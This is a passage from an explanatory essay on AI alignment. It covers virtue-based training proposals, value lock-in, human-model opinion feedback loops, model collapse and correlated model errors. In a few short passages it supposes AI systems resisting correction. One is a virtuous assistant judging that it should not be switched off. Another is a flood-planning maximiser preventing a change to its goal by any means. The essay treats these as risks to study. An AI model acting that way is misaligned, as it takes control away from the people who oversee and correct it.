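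The virtues may also conflict. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a set of principles for AI drawn from Aristotle, one of which is that the assistant should judge every instruction instead of treating it as a command. An assistant with that virtue might judge that it shouldn't be switched off. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a general conflict, in which the conditions under which an AI would flourish seem to clash with human control over its goals and resources. Grietzer would presumably count corrigibility among the virtues, but he defers the question of how the virtues fit together.

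### How one might train it

In an appendix, Grietzer sketches how reinforcement learning could produce such an agent. A reward model, probably built from a language model, would rate each action for a quality such as honesty. The total reward would level off as the ratings added up, so that endless accumulation gained little. He lists four conditions that the quality would have to meet:

- Rewarding honest actions in some situations must make the agent honest in others.
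- Honest actions must usually build up enough useful resources to compete with general power-seeking. An actor could become President of the United States and then get great roles through fame. She could also start in a regional theatre and earn better directors by acting well. The second route has to be about as good.
- For every ability that developers need to train, there must be a way to improve it without losing honesty. A ruthless engineering manager may be the most effective kind, but a nice one can still get better at managing while staying nice.
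- The trained model must help to build a new reward model that human experts judge to be closer to what people mean by honesty, and it must be possible to repeat this.

These are useful because they turn a philosophical claim into falsifiable ones. The third is very demanding because it covers every ability an effective AI needs, and some of these, such as negotiating against a dishonest opponent, may at some point improve faster with a little deceit. The fourth carries the same danger that retraining created for guided diffusion and quantilizers, since each new standard depends partly on the last model's behaviour. Human experts are supposed to catch the errors, but they can do so only where they are able to judge what they are approving.

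### Is it natural for a machine, and who judges?

A reader on The Gradient's newsletter liked the formula but couldn't see why it should be natural for machines. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the reader argued, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which means nothing. If machines have some other excellence, somebody needs to say what it is and why it would resemble human virtue. The reader added that Grietzer forbids imposing outside standards on a practice, yet proposes to impose human standards on machines. Another reader wondered whether the account holds when many agents must coordinate.

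The first objection is partly a misunderstanding. By "natural" Grietzer means roughly stable, coherent and easy to learn, and his argument doesn't require machines to have an essence. Language models have also learned a lot about human practices from what practitioners write. But a model that can predict what a good mathematician would do may not be disposed to do it, and Grietzer doesn't measure how easily training instils that disposition.

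The question of who judges excellence is harder. Tao wrote that the standard for a field should be continually debated, both inside the field and by outside observers, and that a consensus can leave a field unbalanced if nobody corrects it in time. Grietzer goes further and describes the practice itself, with its way of selecting good work, as the intelligence that steers its future. That is reassuring while people do most of the selecting. If AI systems wrote most of the papers and refereed them too, the standard would increasingly be theirs, and it could drift without anyone having broken a rule of the practice. (Whether a standard that changes in this way prevents value lock-in is a further question.)

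Similar doubts came up over *Aligning to Virtues*, a separate proposal from early 2026 to give AIs common-sense virtues such as integrity and kindness. *Aligning to Virtues* argues that people agree about virtues more than about most other values. Critics answered that people agree mainly on the words, since dutifulness could mean duty to the best person or the worst. One critic feared that an AI that played fair would lose to ruthless competitors. The same critic asked whether anyone would want an AI devoted to honesty but careless of consequences to run the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees American air safety, because the critic thought what matters there is whether planes crash. Another commenter replied that a coldly calculating AI told to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes.

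Neither of those systems resembles what Grietzer has in mind. An air safety engineer who didn't think hard about crashes would be bad at air safety, so doing the job well already requires attention to consequences. The worry about ruthless competitors does apply to his proposal, and his second and third training conditions amount to assuming that decent conduct will be competitive enough. The post also concedes that virtues make it harder to tell whether training has worked, because they leave an AI more room for judgement.

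### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, reaches a related position by a different argument. It rejects the view that an AI should satisfy preferences and proposes that it should meet the standards appropriate to its social role. For a narrow tool, such as a journey planner, a learned reward may be good enough, because people can usually say how they weigh cost against comfort. A general-purpose assistant should instead aim at the ideal of a good assistant.

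They suggest that an assistant that meets this ideal doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a request and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also takes other people into account, and might refuse a request to harm them.

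Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this, though they call it something else. The people who compare a chatbot's answers during training usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they would enjoy, so their choices are evidence about a standard. If that is right, the change Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want is less radical than it sounds. The reward model is still a proxy for the standard, however, and training can still over-optimise it.

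The flood planner might act as an adviser to the council. A good adviser could propose the upstream basin, and even mention clearing the houses, provided they explained plainly what the residents would lose. They wouldn't word the report to frighten residents into leaving. The role therefore excludes few useful ideas, unlike a rule to stay close to what engineers usually write.

Both proposals judge conduct by the standards of an activity instead of maximising everyone's total satisfaction. Grietzer takes those standards from the practice's own development, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on them. They give the example of a language model that could write copyrighted stories. Most users might vote for it, but the copyright holders could reasonably have a veto. Negotiation deals better with the therapist on Mars, because the people on Earth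 would have a say in what a therapist may do. But agreement may be slow to reach, and it has to cover situations nobody foresaw.

### What has been tested

Nobody has published a test of Grietzer's central claims. In his Manifund funding proposal, *Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics*, he planned to spend three to four months setting out the claims in detail, beginning to support them with evidence and drawing up testable guidelines for training language models. The project received two donations of 10,000 dollars. In a progress update, Grietzer reported that he had refined the theory and received criticism from experts in decision theory, but had yet to design experiments. Zhi-Xuan is one of his volunteer advisers, so their proposals are not entirely independent.

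Work on virtue in AI more generally is also at an early stage. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that concrete implementations of virtue ethics "remain in their infancy" and that virtues are hard to define. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out a research agenda and deliberately prescribes no single method. It recommends measuring each virtue separately so that trade-offs between them stay visible, whereas Grietzer's rule would need some way to combine the measures.

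The nearest evidence concerns his first training condition, that good conduct should generalise. Tice and colleagues found that it did, but the emergent misalignment experiments found that bad conduct generalises too. Neither line of work gave a model the chance to lie now in order to be more honest later. Researchers could test this with existing language models by training one on its total honesty over a long task and another on the two-part rule, then checking whether only the first lies when given that chance.

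## Whether matching present patterns freezes present values

A practice such as mathematics can correct its own standards, as Tao wanted, but only while people can still change them. An AI that learns one year's standards and then does much of the work in that practice could slow or even prevent later changes to those standards.

The extreme case is value lock-in, which the philosopher William MacAskill defines in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* describes it as a state in which nobody can still change the values that determine the long-term future. MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape only until it sets. He thinks that changes such as the abolition of slavery could easily not have happened, so a world that had locked in its values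 too early might still have slavery.

Values can become locked in without a tyrant imposing them. The blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's observation that if the whole world converged on one value system, there would be much less pressure on those values to change.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI with general, human-level abilities would make lasting lock-in technically possible. Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors think differently, but software can store exact copies of a detailed set of values and check its later versions against them. They concluded that institutions built on such AI could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

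### Why a maximiser would defend its goal

The stability that Armstrong liked in utility functions becomes a danger when people change their minds. Suppose the flood planner's goal is to minimise damage to houses, and it predicts a million euros of damage a year if it keeps that goal. In 2060 the residents decide they would rather let part of the quarter turn back into marsh, and they ask for a planner that allows this. With the new goal, damage would rise to three million a year. Judged by the present goal, the change would add two million euros of damage a year, so the planner has a reason to prevent it by any means that does less damage than that.

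The danger of freezing present values comes from a planner that is powerful enough to overrule the residents and has no rivals. The forum page *what is lock in* links this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a single entity gain power over humanity's future.

The argument assumes a goal that doesn't depend on what people later want. A planner that aimed to give residents whatever they wanted at the time would accept the marsh. It would still have a reason to defend its method of finding out what they wanted, and perhaps to encourage wants that were easy to satisfy.

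A system that imitates engineers has no such reason to keep its pattern unchanged, because preserving the pattern for another thirty years doesn't make today's plan fit it any better. If developers retrain the system on plans that include marshes, it will write such plans. It might argue against retraining if the people it imitates would do so, but that is a fault in the pattern, and developers can choose a different one. In this respect, pattern-matching systems are safer than maximisers.

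Values can also stop changing even if no system is defending them. A model repeats the views in its training text, people pick up some of those views, and then they write the text used to train the next model.

### A loop between people and a model

Suppose 60 per cent of people hold one opinion and 40 per cent hold another. A model gives the majority view 70 per cent of the time, and in each round the split among people moves a tenth of the way towards the model's.

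Under the formula for training with a KL penalty, at β = 1, a reward only 0.44 points higher for the majority view shifts a model's split between majority and minority views from 60–40 to 70–30. Raters might give that much extra to the answer that sounds familiar.

In the first round the majority grows from 60 to 61 per cent. If developers don't retrain the model, it keeps giving the majority view 70 per cent of the time, and the majority grows towards 70 per cent but not past it. If they retrain it every round, and it always gives the majority view ten points more often than people hold it, the majority grows by a point a round until it reaches 90 per cent. The model then gives only the majority view, and the minority loses a tenth of its remaining members each round. If the model instead gives each view exactly as often as people hold it, opinion doesn't change.

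| Round | Model fixed at 70% | Retrained, always ten points over | Exact copy of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 70% | 60% |
| 30 | 69.6% | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 69.9% | 98.8% | 60% |

Retraining therefore makes things worse if the model exaggerates, but better if the model is accurate and people have something to learn. Suppose the majority is wrong, and the evidence alone would eventually reduce its share to 20 per cent. In each round people also move a tenth of the way towards that figure. If developers update the model every round to match current opinion exactly, the share does fall to 20 per cent. If the model exactly matches the original mix and nobody updates it, the share stops at 40 per cent, halfway between 20 per cent and where it started.

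Evidence that pulls this strongly also overcomes the exaggerating model. But if people move only a fiftieth of the way towards the evidence each round, the majority grows from 60 to 70 per cent and stays there, although the evidence still points to 20 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the rule that people move towards whatever mix of opinions they hear is crude. An exact copy may also do more harm than it does here if people spend time with the model instead of the evidence. But the example shows two separate ways a model can freeze opinion. It can overstate the majority view, or it can start out accurate and go out of date.

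### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to find such a loop, using a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, so the term covers factual mistakes as well as values.

In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number, such as the height of the worst flood in a century. Each person takes a noisy measurement every round, combines it with what the AI last reported, and tells the AI the result and how confident they are. The AI pools these reports and sends its own estimate back to everyone. The AI weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's by λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value.

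The trouble is that people treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains theirs. They count their own evidence twice, report the inflated confidence, and count it again when it comes back. If each person starts with one unit of confidence, the AI collects (N − 1) · λ₁ units, and each person gets back

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

When this product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add confidence at a steady rate, so new evidence soon makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of settling on the true value. When the product is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach the truth eventually. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. All 15 simulated runs with a product of 1.1 settled on a wrong value.

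The theorem doesn't show that the group's error will be large. The frozen estimate still draws on many honest early measurements, so it could be 4.19 metres when the true value is 4.20, a difference that would hardly matter for a levee. Freezing matters more where the right answer changes over time or the early evidence was biased, and both seem common with values.

The threshold also depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it averaged instead, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would be just λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's stated confidence at more than face value. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. They also leave out sources of outside information, such as fact-checking or abilities a model acquires without copying people, and regard their effect as an open question.

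The simulation used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. Each simulated person started with an opinion taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The topics included population decline and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court. The authority read everyone's opinions and reported a summary, and the simulated people updated their views according to how much they had been told to trust it.

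On each of the four topics, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9. The result held across eight runs.

This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but copies of one language model are a poor substitute for 100 people. The instructions presented the authority as an expert, and the copies received no new evidence from outside. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied a similar loop among identical models. It cites work in which AI-only groups lost diversity while mixed groups of people and AIs kept more of it, and preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks.

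### What the chat records show

The third part of Qiu and colleagues' case uses WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with narrow concepts grouped under broader ones. Their main analysis used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

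They measured diversity by how far up the tree one has to go to find a group containing two randomly chosen concepts. For a tree T and the smallest group T_uv that contains concepts u and v,

D = 1 − log E[|T| / |T_uv|] / log |T|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of concepts. If random pairs have nothing in common except the whole tree, D is 1. If all the concepts are identical, it is 0. In a tree of a million concepts where every pair shares a group of a thousand, it is 0.5.

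Qiu and colleagues tested two predictions. The first was that diversity in people's messages would fall over time. For value-related concepts, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. The researchers accept that this result is ambiguous.

The second prediction was that the trend would turn downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model, since OpenAI had trained it on more recent human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches with available data. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch is probably related to the switch.

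A further analysis covered only the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for the individual user, the date, the language and several other things. The estimated change after new versions was negative for all six measures of diversity, but statistically significant for only two. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Even if the bends are real, they don't establish a loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may ask a better model for different things. To establish a loop, the researchers would have to show that users' views changed, that the changed views entered the training data, and that the next model passed them on. The records contain what people typed, which may be a poor guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't certain why the drops occur. They call their evidence early-stage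 and recommend randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 participants, measured people's values before and after they talked to language models and reports a temporary shift towards personal concerns. If such shifts usually fade, a single conversation does not freeze a person's values. The effect may not have time to fade in people who consult a model every day, but the experiment leaves that open.

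### Models that learn from models

A loop can also form without changing anyone's mind, because models increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and they call the result model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In the late stage, its output varies little and barely resembles the original.

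Sampling alone can eliminate minority views. Suppose each model learns perfectly from 100 statements written by the one before. A view that one person in a hundred holds has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample, and once it is gone, no later model can recover it. Larger minority views can eventually disappear in the same way. The exact copy in the earlier example would not stay at 60 to 40 if each version learned only from a finite sample of the last version's output. It would drift until only one view was left, with a 60 per cent chance that this was the original majority's.

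In their main language experiment, the researchers trained a small model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a new data set, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how many words a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. It was 34 after training on the real articles. They report a loss of 20 to 28 points for later versions that saw no real data, but only minor losses when they kept a random 10 per cent of the original. Later versions wrote more of what the first model found likely, along with some strange text that it would never have written. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed one symbol in their theory section.)

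Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made the more important correction in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointing out that developers don't normally throw away their old data. The researchers trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it.

They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If each round replaces the data, the extra error after n rounds is proportional to n. If data accumulate, it is at most proportional to

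1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.65. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total, so its errors count for less.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it finds that collapse persists in mixed data unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero. But it uses "collapse" to mean that a model stays worse than one trained on the same amount of real data, while the other paper uses it to mean that errors keep growing without limit, so both results can be true. *Position*, a 2025 paper subtitled "Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think", counted eight definitions in 28 papers. It argues that the predictions of catastrophe mostly rest on unrealistic assumptions, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. *Context Collapse* (2026) similarly concludes that careful accumulation can prevent a catastrophe but not every harm.

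For values, rare cases may matter most. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories. Opposition to slavery was once rare, and a model that reproduced only the main features of opinion would have left it out.

### How alike the models are

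People could escape a loop that runs through one model by consulting several, if the models had different faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models make different errors. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

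*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At face value, this means that averaging the three reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. But the figure probably overstates how much the models share. Two forecasters who gave every event a chance of about 50 per cent, for unrelated reasons, would also make nearly identical errors, because both would be about 50 percentage points too low whenever the event happened and about 50 too high whenever it didn't.

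Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters on the website Metaculus had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. But the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled, so it can't rule out such influence elsewhere.

Different models can give similar answers even to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had models answer 100 such prompts 50 times each and measured how similar the answers were, using a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

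Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that such a program will rate answers to the same prompt as similar even if they express different ideas. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the main threshold in Jiang and colleagues' original paper. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. The rest included comparisons to a pickpocket and a glacier, and changing the prompt produced more variety. They concluded that the published evidence doesn't settle the question, partly because nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts.

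*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compares models with people on a creative task. Every human group produced more varied ideas than any simulated group. The human groups' output also became less varied when AI supplied the ideas. When people supplied the ideas and AI only improved the wording, the ideas stayed almost as varied, though the style converged.

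Together, these measurements make it likely that switching between models restores only part of the lost variety. But they cover facts, forecasts and creative writing, and similar metaphors don't necessarily mean similar moral views.

### Who updates the pattern

One remedy is to keep retraining on new human data. With retraining, the loop with strong evidence reached 20 per cent instead of stopping at 40. Retraining works less well if the people writing the new data have learned from the old model. Developers can try to filter out text that a model wrote, but a person who has adopted a model's opinion will express it in their own words. People who never use chatbots could supply cleaner data, though there may soon be few of them and they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

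Keeping old data protects rare views from disappearing, but it also slows a model's response when people change their minds, an effect that the work on model collapse doesn't measure. Suppose people write the same amount every year, and 60 per cent of them hold some view for ten years but only 20 per cent do for the next ten. A model trained on all twenty years gives the view 40 per cent of the time, twice as often as people now hold it. Developers could give recent text more weight, but that text also includes most of what models have written.

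Separate models for separate people might preserve more variety. In a simulation of writing habits, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that a shared model that learned from its users left the least diversity in the long run, and personalised models left the most. Qiu and colleagues reply that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both may be right, because the personalised models in the simulation stayed very close to their users, which kept people different from each other but wouldn't help any of them to change.

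A more ambitious system would model how views change as well as current views. If support for some reform went from 40 to 50 to 60 per cent over three decades, the system could expect 70 per cent next instead of treating 60 as final. But if it then represents the views of that predicted 70 per cent, it may bring about the change it predicted, like the forecasts that empty the low-lying quarter. Trends also include changes that people later regret. A system would do better to learn which arguments and experiences changed people's minds, and to offer those instead of the expected result. It would still need a standard for telling good reasons from effective propaganda. Steiner would look for that standard in people's preferences about how others should model them, and Grietzer in practices that develop by their own criteria. Either source could come to depend on what models write.

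Narrow goals help mainly against the maximiser. A planner that only has to write this year's plan within this year's budget gains little from controlling what residents want in 2060. Narrow goals do much less to prevent the loop. A writing assistant has a very narrow goal, yet Qiu and colleagues cite research in which such assistants influenced their users' opinions. The experiment on ideas and wording suggests that how people use the assistant probably matters more than how narrow its goal is.

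Under all of these remedies, someone must still decide when to update the pattern, whose data to use and which changes to accept. At present, the companies that train the models make most of these decisions. A pattern-matching system won't resist an update or object if its owners refuse to make one. A government that wanted to preserve its values could keep an old model in its schools and courts for decades, and the model would help even without a goal of its own. Laws could require regular updates or give outsiders a say in them. Lawmakers would then have to decide how to tell whether a view is disappearing from the data because people were persuaded to abandon it or only because it is no longer being sampled.
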